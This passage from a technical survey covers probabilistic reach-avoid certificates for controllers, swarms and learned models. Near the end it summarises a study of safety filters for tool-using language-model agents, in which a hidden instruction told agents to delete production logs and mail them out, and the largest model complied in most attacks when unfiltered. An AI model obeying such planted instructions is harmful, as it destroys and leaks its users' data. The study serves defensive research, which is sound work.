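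V(A) = 0.96, V(X) = 0.86, V(G) = 0, V(D) = 17.

The threshold 1/(1 − p) is about 16.7, so D satisfies condition 3. The expected next value is 0.05 · 17 = 0.85 from X and 0.9 · 0.96 + 0.1 · 0.86 = 0.95 from A. Each is 0.01 below the value at the current state, so condition 4 holds with ε = 0.01.

A similar function exists for every p below 0.95, but not for p = 0.95, the true probability. For p = 0.95, V(D) would have to be at least 20, so the expected value after crossing would be at least 1 and V could not decrease as required. Because agents never leave G, the certificate for 0.94 also proves that at least 90% of a population reaches G with at most 10% in the ditch until then.

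Unlike a distributional ranking function, V falls only on average. Its value can jump from 0.86 to 17 for an individual agent, so the set of states with V ≤ 1 is not invariant. V also cannot certify the cap in the original narrow passage, because the single-run probability there is 0 if X counts as unsafe.

### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and train it together with the policy network. Their algorithm alternates between a learner, which adjusts the two networks, and a verifier, which tries to prove the four conditions.

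Before the loop starts, the algorithm trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. It also lays a grid over the state space. The learner then minimises a loss that adds up violations of the conditions at selected grid points, estimating the expected next value of V from random samples. The output layer of V produces only positive numbers, so condition 1 holds automatically.

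The verifier has to cover every state, not only the grid points. For this it uses Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the constants of the dynamics, the policy and V, and suppose every state is within distance τ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V · τ. It changes the action by at most L_π · τ, the next state by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and the next value of V by at most L_V times that. It is therefore enough to show that, at each relevant grid point, the expected value of V falls by more than τ · K, where

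K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

To compute a rigorous upper bound on the expected value, the verifier divides the disturbance's range into intervals and propagates each interval's lower and upper limits through the networks, layer by layer. It then weights the resulting bounds by the intervals' probabilities. It checks the conditions on initial and unsafe states in a similar way, one grid cell at a time.

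When a check fails, the verifier passes the failing points to the learner as new training examples. The learner retrains both networks, and the grid becomes finer. This loop repeats until the verifier succeeds or time runs out. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown". To verify a given policy, the learner freezes the policy's weights and trains only V.

The loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because they require a finer grid. For example, if L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and L_V = 5, then K = 20. If V falls by 0.01 per step, τ must be below 0.0005. Covering a unit square then takes about 4 million grid points, and covering a unit cube takes about 27 billion.

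### The first experiments

In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on a two-dimensional linear system with limited control, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. They compared the results with a simpler certificate, which they trained only to prove that the system reaches the target, and derived a safety bound from its values in unsafe states.

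| Task | Probability proved with a reach-avoid supermartingale | Probability proved with the simpler certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none |

A second experiment started from poorly trained policies, with 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With the policy frozen, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved a success probability of at least 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but failed on the pendulum. The failures with frozen policies could mean that the policies were bad or that the search was too weak, because a failed search doesn't give an upper bound on the success probability.

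### Better conditions and polynomial certificates

The four conditions assume that the system never leaves the region where V is defined. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that such a region can be hard to find or may not exist. They compare the supermartingale with several alternatives, including a bounded function h and a number λ between 0 and 1 that satisfy:

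- h ≥ p in initial states, h ≤ 1 in the target and h ≤ 0 in unsafe states;
- in all other states, h(x) is at most λ times the expected value of h after one step.

Applying the last condition repeatedly shows that h(x) is at most the expected value of λ^T, where T is the number of steps to the target and failed runs count as 0. Runs that never end also count as 0, because λ^t shrinks to zero. Since λ^T is at most 1, h(x) is a lower bound on the success probability. Any supermartingale V for p gives such a function through h = 1 − (1 − p)V. In the icy passage, h(A) is 0.9424, slightly below the true success probability of 0.95. For a single initial state, such a certificate exists for every p below the true probability.

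For a fixed λ, the conditions are linear in h. If the dynamics and h are polynomials, one can search for h with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. The search is then a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers handle well.

Cao and colleagues tried polynomial and neural certificates on four two-dimensional systems. On a small linear system from the 2022 experiments, a polynomial of degree 4 proved a probability of 0.8 in under a second. A neural certificate with two hidden layers of four units proved 0.6 in 15 seconds under the supermartingale conditions. It failed at 0.8 under those conditions but succeeded in 22 seconds under the conditions with λ.

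On two other polynomial systems, the neural search found no certificate in its ten allowed rounds, while the polynomial search succeeded in seconds. Only neural certificates could handle the fourth system, because its dynamics contain a sine. They proved a bound of 0.6 in 47 to 183 seconds, depending on the conditions and network size. None of the four systems had a neural policy, so these results compare the certificates but don't measure how hard a learned policy is to verify.

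### One polynomial per step

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate polynomial for each number of remaining steps. The polynomial for k steps is a lower bound on the probability of success within k steps, up to error terms that the optimisation keeps small. The method is an approximate form of value iteration.

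Several low-degree polynomials can replace a single high-degree one. For a linearised aircraft model with three state variables, polynomials of degree 6 proved a success probability of 0.55 within 10 steps, 0.82 within 20 and 0.99 within 30. The longest of these computations took 19 minutes. A single polynomial for all steps proved nothing at degree 20 and a probability of 0.70 at degree 24. For the temperatures of three connected rooms, polynomials of degree 6 proved a success probability of 0.74, compared with 0.82 in simulation, and the computation took 100 minutes.

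The method can also search for a controller. In one two-dimensional system, simulated runs succeeded 19% of the time without control and 95% of the time with the computed controller, which had a proved lower bound of 93%. All the controllers that Mazouz and colleagues computed, including this one, were linear functions of the state. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so one would first have to replace it with polynomial bounds.

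The version with a single polynomial R has a gap. With the error terms set to zero, it requires R ≤ 1 in the target, R ≤ 0 in unsafe states, and R(x) no greater than the expected value of R at the next state elsewhere. It then treats R(x) as a lower bound on the success probability. A policy that waits forever in A can satisfy these conditions without ever reaching the target. The false proof for the icy passage has the same flaw, which fixed-point certificates rule out with a distance function.

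Cao and colleagues state the missing assumption that a run almost surely eventually enters the target or the unsafe set. The benchmarks satisfy it because they have Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set. Even under this assumption, R bounds the probability of eventual success, whereas the theorem states a bound on the probability of success by a deadline.

Gaussian noise causes another problem for all the polynomial bounds of Mazouz and colleagues. A polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit, so it can't stay small on an unsafe set that stretches to infinity. Their one-dimensional benchmarks therefore use short unsafe intervals such as 3.0 to 3.3. The noise can carry the state beyond the interval, where the conditions don't limit R and it can be large. The proof doesn't cover these jumps, so the reported bounds need a correction. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by using bounded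 disturbances and imposing the conditions on every state the system can reach in one step.

### Proof during training, and the limit on dimension

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, certify systems described by stochastic differential equations, which evolve in continuous time under random noise. The certificate is again a nonnegative function, at most 1 in initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states. Instead of decreasing in expectation at each step, it must have a negative expected rate of change outside the target and the unsafe set.

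One method uses a single loss instead of alternating between a learner and a verifier. The algorithm divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible violation of each condition on each cell. It adds these up and trains the network to reduce the total. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate check is needed. During training, the algorithm splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a margin.

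All the results in the table prove a success probability of at least 0.95. Geometric Brownian motion is a simple process whose noise grows with the state, so it is a convenient benchmark in any dimension.

| System | Dimension | Trains a neural controller too? | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | No | 607 | 14 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | No | 7,319 | 11 min |
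| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | No | 61,228 | 71 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | No | 342,208 | 32 h |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 3,944 | 5 min |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Yes | 68,502 | 3.9 h |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Yes | 167,411 | 23 h |

An earlier method, which trains the certificate first and checks it afterwards, ran out of memory on the three-dimensional Brownian motion. The new method reaches five dimensions, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension. The largest systems verified with a neural controller have three dimensions.

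Polynomial certificates avoid the grid but also scale poorly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 6 has up to 84 terms in 3 variables and 8,008 in 10. Mazouz and colleagues report that the worst-case amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of terms, so going from 3 to 10 variables multiplies that amount by several hundred thousand.

For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at randomly sampled states. They train the certificate network by any method, then fix everything except the weights of its last layer. A linear program finds values for these weights that satisfy the conditions at every sample. The number of samples needed depends on the number of these weights, not on the dimension. For a ten-dimensional Brownian motion, the method used a million samples and took 94 seconds to produce a probability bound of 0.999994.

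This probability bound follows only if the conditions hold everywhere in the state space, which the method doesn't prove. The samples show, with confidence 1 − 10^−9, that the conditions hold except on at most 0.013% of the state space. In ten dimensions, if the state space is a box, a smaller box with that share of its volume has sides about 41% as long, so many runs could pass through it.

### Other guarantees for neural controllers

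*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) analyzes systems with a ReLU controller over a fixed number of steps, without probabilities. Forward analysis checks whether all runs from a set of initial states succeed, and backward analysis searches for the initial states from which they do. If every run is in the goal at step N and safe until then, so is the whole population, whatever its initial distribution within that set. But this kind of test can't certify the narrow passage, where some agents are allowed in X and others are not.

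Another approach is to bound the worst case over all controllers. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assumes a list of permitted actions for each state. It uses value iteration to compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, choosing the most dangerous permitted action at each step. No controller that keeps to the list can exceed this probability, so the neural network doesn't need to be inspected. In the icy passage, this shows that the agent falls into the ditch with probability at most 5% under any policy that keeps to the list. It doesn't show that the agent reaches the goal, since a controller that always stays in place is also permitted.

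*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) gives a statistical guarantee instead. It scores each test run, sorts the scores and takes, for example, the 950th lowest of 999. A new run then scores no higher than this value with probability at least 95%. The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same source as the test runs, whereas a supermartingale covers every initial state in the chosen set.

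### Learned certificates without a proof

Some researchers train certificates without verifying them. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the lowest-cost policy that reaches its goal safely with a required probability. They define a value function that gives a lower bound on the success probability, and train a network to approximate it alongside the policy.

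The exact value function is a valid certificate, but its bound is very conservative on long tasks because the function discounts success by a factor γ for each step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps gets a bound of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the value by an estimate of the average discount on successful runs. They state that the result is no longer a certified bound, and use it to decide in which states the policy should reduce cost and in which it should first become more reliable.

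Policies trained with the certificate reached the goal in 94% of runs for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a simulated running robot, both with random noise in the actions. Policies trained with a simpler value function that rewards only arrival at the target succeeded in 32% and 44% of runs. These measured rates show that the certificate is a useful training signal, but they don't certify any policy.

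A certificate can also be used to test policies. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, study families of similar tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle to a goal that is a little further away each time. They use example runs on the first few tasks to train a function that should be nonnegative in safe states, be negative in unsafe states, and decrease until the goal is reached. They then run learned policies on new tasks and count the states where these conditions fail.

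In the car environments, policies trained on 5 tasks were tested on 15 new ones. In these and two robot-arm environments, policies with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. In tasks with obstacles, this relationship is partly automatic, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The violations can still show where a policy stops making progress, which a success rate can't. The theorem behind the test covers only the example runs of deterministic systems, so a policy with no violations on the tested tasks could still fail on another.

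### Could the loop prove a distributional requirement?

In a finite MDP, Farkas' lemma turns each condition of a distributional certificate into one inequality per state. The same argument works for continuous states, with one inequality per point. For functions V and W on states, let R(μ) be the average of V under μ, and let I be the set of distributions under which the average of W is at least 0. Suppose the target requires the average of a function g to be at least 0. For the target "at least 90% in the goal", g is 0.1 in the goal and −0.9 elsewhere.

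Write PV(x) and PW(x) for the expected values of V and W one step after x. Closure and decrease follow if there are nonnegative numbers y1, z1, y2 and z2 such that, for every state x,

PW(x) ≥ y1 · W(x) − z1 · g(x),

V(x) − PV(x) − 1 ≥ y2 · W(x) − z2 · g(x).

This follows from averaging both sides over any distribution in I but outside the target. The average of W is at least 0 and the average of g is negative, so the averaged right-hand sides are at least 0. In the narrow passage, the earlier certificate meets the second inequality with y2 = 0 and z2 = 10, since both sides equal 9 in A and X and −1 in G.

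These inequalities compare a function with its expected value after one step, and the verifier in the learner-verifier loop already makes this comparison for V. The loop could therefore train V and W as networks, together with the four multipliers. This construction follows from the definitions and would have the same limit on dimension, but nobody appears to have published an implementation.

A grid check also needs some slack at every point. For R, slack is easy to create, for example by doubling V in the narrow passage and setting z2 = 15. For W, the slack depends on the policy. The closure inequality has no slack when the "go" probability is 0.1, and a slack of 0.01 when it is 0.09.

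## Does the guarantee hold for a finite swarm or an inexact model?

A distributional certificate proves a statement about exact proportions, calculated from exact transition probabilities. A real swarm has a finite number of robots, and its transition probabilities are estimates. Either difference can make the swarm violate the requirement. The remedy is to keep the calculated proportions away from their limits by a margin that depends on the number of robots and the quality of the model.

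### One hundred agents in the narrow passage

Suppose 100 agents start in A and each enters the passage on the first step with probability 0.1. The number in the passage after that step is binomial with mean 10 and exceeds 10 with probability 0.42. The swarm breaks the 10% cap at step 1 or step 2 with probability 0.60, even though the policy's certificate is valid.

Adding agents doesn't help, because the calculated share lies exactly on the cap, so even tiny fluctuations can push the actual share over it. With 10,000 agents, the probability of a violation at step 1 is 0.49.

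The target is less of a problem. Agents never leave G, so 90% of a finite swarm will eventually be there with probability 1, and randomness only affects when this happens.

*Probabilistic Control of Heterogeneous Swarms Subject to Graph Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) interprets a calculated share either as the expected share of agents in a place or as the value that the actual share approaches as the number of agents goes to infinity. Neither interpretation limits how far the actual share can be from the calculated one in a single run with 100 agents.

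An operator who can address agents individually can avoid the problem in this example by sending ten specific agents at each step. This removes the randomness of the policy but not of the transitions, so the number of agents that fall into the ditch in the icy passage would still vary.

### Adding a margin

Fu and Dubey replace the requirement with one that a finite swarm can meet. At some fixed step t*, the probability that at least a share α of the agents is in the target must be at least 1 − δ_r. At each step up to t*, the probability that at most a share β is in the unsafe region must be at least 1 − δ_u.

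Their method follows two quantities over time. One is the calculated distribution μ_t, as before. The other is an estimate Σ_t of the covariance matrix, which describes how the actual shares scatter around it:

Σ_{t+1} = H_t Σ_t H_tᵀ + Λ_t / N.

The matrix H_t describes how a small deviation in the current shares changes the next ones. The term Λ_t / N is the covariance added by the agents' independent random moves in this step. Σ_t gives the standard deviation σ of the share in any region.

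Cantelli's inequality then turns σ into a margin. For any random quantity with standard deviation σ, the probability of exceeding the mean by d or more is at most σ² / (σ² + d²). This is at most δ if

d ≥ √((1 − δ)/δ) · σ.

So the mean share in the unsafe region must stay at least this far below β, and the mean share in the target must be this far above α.

For δ = 0.05 the factor is √19, or about 4.36. In the narrow passage, the share in X at step 1 has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), so the condition is

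0.1 − p ≥ 4.36 · √(p(1 − p)/N).

| Agents | Largest p by Cantelli's inequality | Largest p by the exact binomial distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 0.095 |

For 100 agents, the margin takes up almost three quarters of the cap. It also increases the number of steps needed from 23 under the original policy to 127. With p = 0.028, the calculated share in G must reach 97.2% before Cantelli's inequality guarantees 90% with probability 0.95.

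Cantelli's inequality is this cautious because it uses only the mean and the variance. The exact binomial calculation gives a better answer here, but it requires the agents to be independent. Agents that react to the current distribution influence each other, so the number in a region is no longer binomial.

### What the margin leaves open

The recursions are exact for a memoryless policy but not for one that reacts to the distribution. For example, under the policy that goes with probability 1/(1 + 10 μ(A)), the share that enters the passage is a nonlinear function of the share in A, so its average differs from its value at the average share. The formula for Σ_t also approximates this function as linear near the calculated stream.

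A rigorous certificate for such policies therefore also needs bounds on the errors in the mean and the variance at each step. Fu and Dubey prove that the guarantee holds once one adds these bounds to the margins. However, they assume that the bounds are available and give no procedure for computing them. They report only the approximate margins in their experiments.

The guarantee also treats each step separately, so a 5% probability of violation at every step allows a much larger probability of at least one violation during the run. For 100 agents with p = 0.028, Cantelli's bounds for all the steps up to 127 add up to about 1.3, which is above 1 and so gives no information about the whole run. The exact binomial probabilities add up to less than 0.001, so the policy is very safe. Even with p = 0.05, the probability that 100 agents ever break the cap is below 0.04, and that policy's calculated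 arrival time is 46 steps.

For a memoryless policy, a distributional certificate can bound the failure probability over the whole run. If p = 0.09 and both limits are tightened by one percentage point, to at most 9% in X and at least 91% in G, the invariant μ(X) ≤ 0.09 and the ranking function R(μ) = 136 μ(A) + 12 μ(X) prove the tightened requirement with a deadline of 136 steps. Agents move independently, so by Hoeffding's inequality the actual share exceeds the calculated one by 0.01 or more with probability at most exp(−2N · 0.01²) at any given step. For 100,000 agents this is about 2 in a billion. Summing over the steps before the deadline gives a total failure probability below one in a million.

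With 10,000 agents and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the same argument needs a margin of just over two points. With 100 agents it would need about 20 points, twice the cap. This use of the deadline follows from the definitions, and Fu and Dubey don't use distributional certificates.

### Experiments with finite fleets

Fu and Dubey improve an initial policy in small steps. At each step they approximate the calculated stream by a linear function of the policy's parameters, hold the variances fixed and solve a convex optimisation problem. They then recompute the variances and keep the new policy if it does better on a score that combines reward and violations. Their baseline, a linear program, imposes the limits on the calculated shares without any margin.

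In the grid with three openings, at least 30% of the agents must reach the targets with probability 0.9. The 30% cap on each opening may fail with probability at most 0.4. The violation rates in the table come from simulation.

| Agents | Linear program: highest violation rate at any opening | Policy with margins: highest violation rate | Reward, linear program | Reward, policy with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
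| 20 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 9.38 | 8.97 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 9.37 | 9.23 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 9.38 | 9.28 |

The linear program's violation rate rises towards one half as the fleet grows, because its plan fills an opening to exactly 30%. The policy with margins keeps its violation rate well below the permitted 40%. With 10 agents, the method found no policy that satisfied the method's conditions, although the policy it returned met both requirements in simulation.

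A second experiment concerns a fleet of electric vehicles that share a transformer. At least 80% of them must be 80% charged after 12 steps, with probability 0.9. At each step, the probability that more than half of the fleet charges fast must be at most 0.3. This limit applies to actions instead of states, which requires only a small change to the variance formula. Under the linear program's policy, more than half of the fleet charged fast with probability 0.45 to 0.52. For fleets of 50 or more, the policy with margins lowered this probability to at most 0.08 and reduced the reward by 4% to 8%. For the smallest fleet, the probability was 0.27, and the approximate condition failed.

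The comparison would be fairer if the linear program also had margins. Its policy depends only on the state and the time, and in both experiments all agents start in the same state. The agents are therefore independent, the number in any region is binomial, and each Cantelli condition becomes a fixed limit on the mean. For 100 vehicles, the limit on fast charging falls from 50% to about 42.4%, which a linear program could handle exactly because the constraint is still linear. The policy that Fu and Dubey computed for 100 vehicles also keeps fast charging at around 42%. They didn't test a linear program with tightened limits, so their results don't show how much their policy gains from reacting to the current distribution.

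Other work bounds the gap between finite populations and the limit in problems without a chance constraint. The survey *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many such bounds, whose rates depend on the model, the dimension and the distance measure. It notes that the error remains controllable under constraints in some models.

### Limits on the number of agents

Some requirements, such as "one robot on the bridge at a time", limit the number of agents instead of their share. One agent's share goes to zero as N grows, so no fixed bound on the share expresses this limit for every swarm size.

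In *Optimally Controlling a Random Population*, Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke (2024) studied whether a controller can, for every finite N, bring all N agents into the target with probability 1. The controller sees where all the agents are and sends every agent the same command. Each agent then moves at random, independently of the others.

In their example, the controller repeats one command until exactly one agent is in an intermediate state, then guides that agent to the target and starts again. If two agents were in the intermediate state, the next command could split them between two states that need opposite commands, and at least one of them would be lost. The strategy works for every swarm size N, but the chance of finding exactly one agent in the intermediate state falls exponentially with N, so the strategy would take extremely long for a large swarm.

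Gimbert and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Their algorithm looks for a set of configurations and permitted commands that the population never leaves and from which a path to the target always exists. This set is close to a certificate, and to describe it the algorithm only needs to distinguish counts up to the number of states and can treat any larger count as unlimited. The method has no thresholds such as 90%, and it applies only to success with probability 1.

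### When the model is slightly wrong

The muddy passage held back a fifth of its occupants. More generally, suppose that each agent in X stays there for another step with probability q. With p = 0.1, the share in X at step 2 is

0.09 + 0.1q.

The requirement fails as soon as q is above 0.1. A slower policy tolerates more mud:

| Probability of "go" | Largest q for which the cap holds | Arrival step if q = 0 |
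|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 23 |
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 46 |

One certificate can cover a range of models. For p = 0.1, the certificate can use I = {μ(X) ≤ 0.1} and twice the old ranking function, R(μ) = 220 μ(A) + 20 μ(X). If q is at most 0.1, every distribution in I has a share of at most 0.1 in X after the next step. R also falls by 20 μ(A) + 20(1 − q) μ(X), which is more than 1.8 whenever μ is outside the target. The certificate therefore proves the requirement for every q from 0 to 0.1.

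With R, I and the policy fixed, both sides of every condition are affine in q, so checking the two ends of its range is enough. If several states have uncertain transitions, one can pick the worst case for each state separately, because the shares that multiply the transition probabilities are never negative. The conditions concern one step at a time, so the proof also holds if q changes during the run or rises when the passage is crowded, as long as it never exceeds 0.1.

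The 2024 algorithm of Akshay and colleagues takes exact transition probabilities as input, so it doesn't include this extension. A user could apply the extension to any certificate the algorithm finds, provided the certificate has some slack.

The range for q often comes from data. If an engineer watches 29 agents cross and none gets stuck, then q is at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, because a larger q would produce 29 clean crossings with probability below 0.05. The policy with p = 0.05 needs only four clean crossings. The 95% is confidence in the bound on q and is separate from any probability in the swarm's movements. If the sample was unlucky, the true q may lie outside the range, and the proof may then not apply to the real swarm.

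### What samples alone cannot prove

Observation works in this example because crossings that take too long are common if q is large. Very rare events are harder to detect this way. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) examines whether samples can certify that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. The learner can try actions and see the results, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale V, a nonnegative function on states that falls on average by at least a fixed positive amount at each step outside the target.

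Their answer is no. Suppose an agent leaves a muddy state with probability ε per step. If ε is 0, the agent never reaches the target, and if ε is positive, it reaches it with probability 1. Seeing the exit at least once with probability 0.95 takes about 3,000 samples if ε is 0.001, and about 3 million if ε is 0.000001. So no sample size that depends only on the MDP's size and the desired confidence is enough for every ε. Checking a proposed V from samples also fails, because whether V is valid depends on whether ε is zero.

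The published proof for learning a certificate has a gap because it assumes that a learner can't produce a correct V before it has seen the exit, but the learner could guess one. If it guesses V = 1 in the muddy state and V = 0 in the target, V falls by ε on average, so the guess is correct for every positive ε.

A slightly larger example fixes the proof. An agent moves back and forth at random between two states, a and b, one of which has a rare exit to the target. A valid V must be larger in the state without the exit. Until the learner has seen the exit, the samples look the same whichever state has it, so any V it guesses is invalid in at least one of the two cases.

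The result changes if the learner knows a lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. The learner can then estimate the transition probabilities and let V be the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla prove that V is also valid in the true model if the total error in the probabilities is less than 1/B, where B is the largest value of V.

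The number of samples is polynomial in the size of the MDP and in D · (2/p_min)^D, where D is the greatest distance from any state to the target, in steps. It therefore grows exponentially with D. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, the factor (2/p_min)^D is about 10^13. They leave open whether this growth is necessary.

The condition on B is often much stricter than necessary. For the narrow passage with p = 0.1, V is 11 in A and 1 in X, so B = 11. The theorem then covers mud only up to about q = 0.045, although V remains valid for every q below 1. V remained valid for the true model in all seven test models, but the condition held in only four. In a model with 100 states, one rare transition raised B to 10,667 and the condition failed by a wide margin, yet V still fell by at least 0.958 per step on average.

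Other methods also depend on knowing which events are possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each transition probability only as an interval. Verification reduces to analyzing an ordinary MDP if every interval either is zero or excludes zero, but not if some interval includes both zero and positive values. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) studies systems with random disturbances of unknown distribution. Under a mild assumption, such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state exactly when the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Finding such a region requires knowing the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities,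 so samples are needed only to estimate the chance of reaching it within a fixed time.

All of these results concern single runs. A distributional requirement is easier to confirm from data in one respect. If it holds with some slack, the stream is inside the target after a finite number of steps, and an accurate enough model suffices to prove this. If the requirement holds only with equality, as in the narrow passage with p = 0.1, no finite amount of data about the actual "go" probability can confirm it.

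### Certificates from the logs of AI agents

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei apply this kind of reasoning to software agents built on language models, using transition probabilities taken from logs. Their worst-case bound on the risk of harm holds for any controller behind a filter that lets through only permitted actions.

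An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write permission", and their values form the state. For every state and action, the engineer lists the possible outcomes and sets a number n of observations before looking at the logs. The method uses exactly the first n observations because an agent's earlier results affect which actions it tries next, so the total number of observations depends on their outcomes.

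If a state–action pair has k possible outcomes, the method treats as possible every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2) · m/δ)),

where m is the number of such pairs and 1 − δ is the required confidence. If the logs contain fewer than n observations, every distribution over the listed outcomes counts as possible. Value iteration then assumes the worst distribution and the worst permitted action at every step.

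On a grid with known probabilities, a filter built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2%, while its true worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 100 repetitions at each of two log sizes, each with new logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

Baheri and Wei used a file-system sandbox to test a hazard that never appeared in the logs. A filter that took the observed frequencies to be exact certified the risk as zero, but an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The cautious filter blocked the dangerous actions and forbade only 4.2% of the state–action pairs. They then ran one scripted agent and six language-model controllers behind the cautious filter for 150 episodes each, and none caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. Without the filter, one of the controllers caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes. Some episodes included a hidden instruction to delete production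 logs and mail them out. The largest model followed that instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the filter and in none with the filter.

The guarantee can be invalid if the engineer leaves an outcome off the list, or omits a fact and the next state then depends on the agent's earlier history. Baheri and Wei allow a small dependence on history, of size η, which adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk over T steps. A statistical test on the logs can detect such a dependence but can't rule it out. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact "the agent has confirmation" from the sandbox, the test flagged four of the seven state–action pairs it could examine.

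### Learned dynamics

For systems with continuous states, the model may be a neural network trained on observations. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, use networks whose weights are random. The posterior distribution over the weights expresses how uncertain the model remains after training. The method divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the goal, as in value iteration. For each cell, it calculates a lower bound on the probability that a run starting there reaches the goal in time while avoiding unsafe states.

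They tested it on a simulated puck that has to move around obstacles. The learned policies succeeded in about 80% of simulated runs, but the certified probability, averaged over all cells, was only about 0.2. After the method chose new actions to raise the certified bound, the average rose to between 0.60 and 0.79 in the three obstacle layouts, and the success rate rose to between 94% and 100%.

The bound is valid only for the given posterior. On one layout, Wicker and colleagues compared two ways of approximating that posterior. Variational inference, which is known to underestimate uncertainty, gave an average certified probability of 0.40 for the learned policy, while the more rigorous Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.21. An overconfident posterior can therefore produce a stronger certificate.

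Their model also draws new weights at every step, which averages over the uncertainty and could hide a failure to meet a distributional requirement. Suppose that in the narrow passage q is either 0 or 0.2, each with probability one half. The averaged model has q = 0.1, and with p = 0.1 it meets the requirement exactly. But in the real passage, q has the same value for all agents. If that value is 0.2, the share in X reaches 11%, so the requirement fails with probability one half. Uncertainty about the model is therefore interpreted as chance, even when the agents' movements are interpreted as mass.

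### Learning under population limits

The closest distributional counterpart comes from reinforcement learning for large populations. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, impose a limit on the whole distribution at every step while the algorithm is still learning how agents move. It uses its current model to predict the distribution at each step and adds a margin for the model's error:

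h(predicted distribution) ≥ L · C_t.

The original constraint is h ≥ 0. C_t bounds the distance between the predicted and true distributions at step t, and L bounds how fast h can change with that distance, so the predicted and true values of h differ by at most the margin L·C_t. This margin shrinks as more data arrive. The guarantee holds with high probability if the model's error estimates are correct, which Jusup and colleagues assume for their ensemble of neural networks.

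The experiment simulated taxi traffic in Shenzhen over three evening hours in 15-minute steps. The algorithm had to send idle vehicles to areas of high demand while keeping the fleet's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, at or above 85% of the maximum. After 80 simulated days, its policy matched one trained with the true dynamics, and the fleet met the entropy requirement throughout. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) uses the same kind of limit for ride-sourcing fleets.

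The method does not address reaching a target, and its guarantee assumes infinitely many agents. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) also provides certificates for policies learned with an approximate model or from data, but these certificates prove that the distribution converges to a desired one, not that it reaches a target safely.

A margin that covers the error in a predicted distribution can grow very large over many steps. In a finite MDP, if the estimated transition probabilities out of each state are off by at most e in total, the share in any region can be off by up to te/2 after t steps. Suppose only the mud in the narrow passage is uncertain and p = 0.05. With the confidence formula of Baheri and Wei, this bound requires about 1.7 million observed crossings, even at the best choice of target step, whereas the interval argument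 needed four clean ones. The bound assumes that errors add up in the worst direction at every step, while a certificate only has to cover the error of one step at a time.

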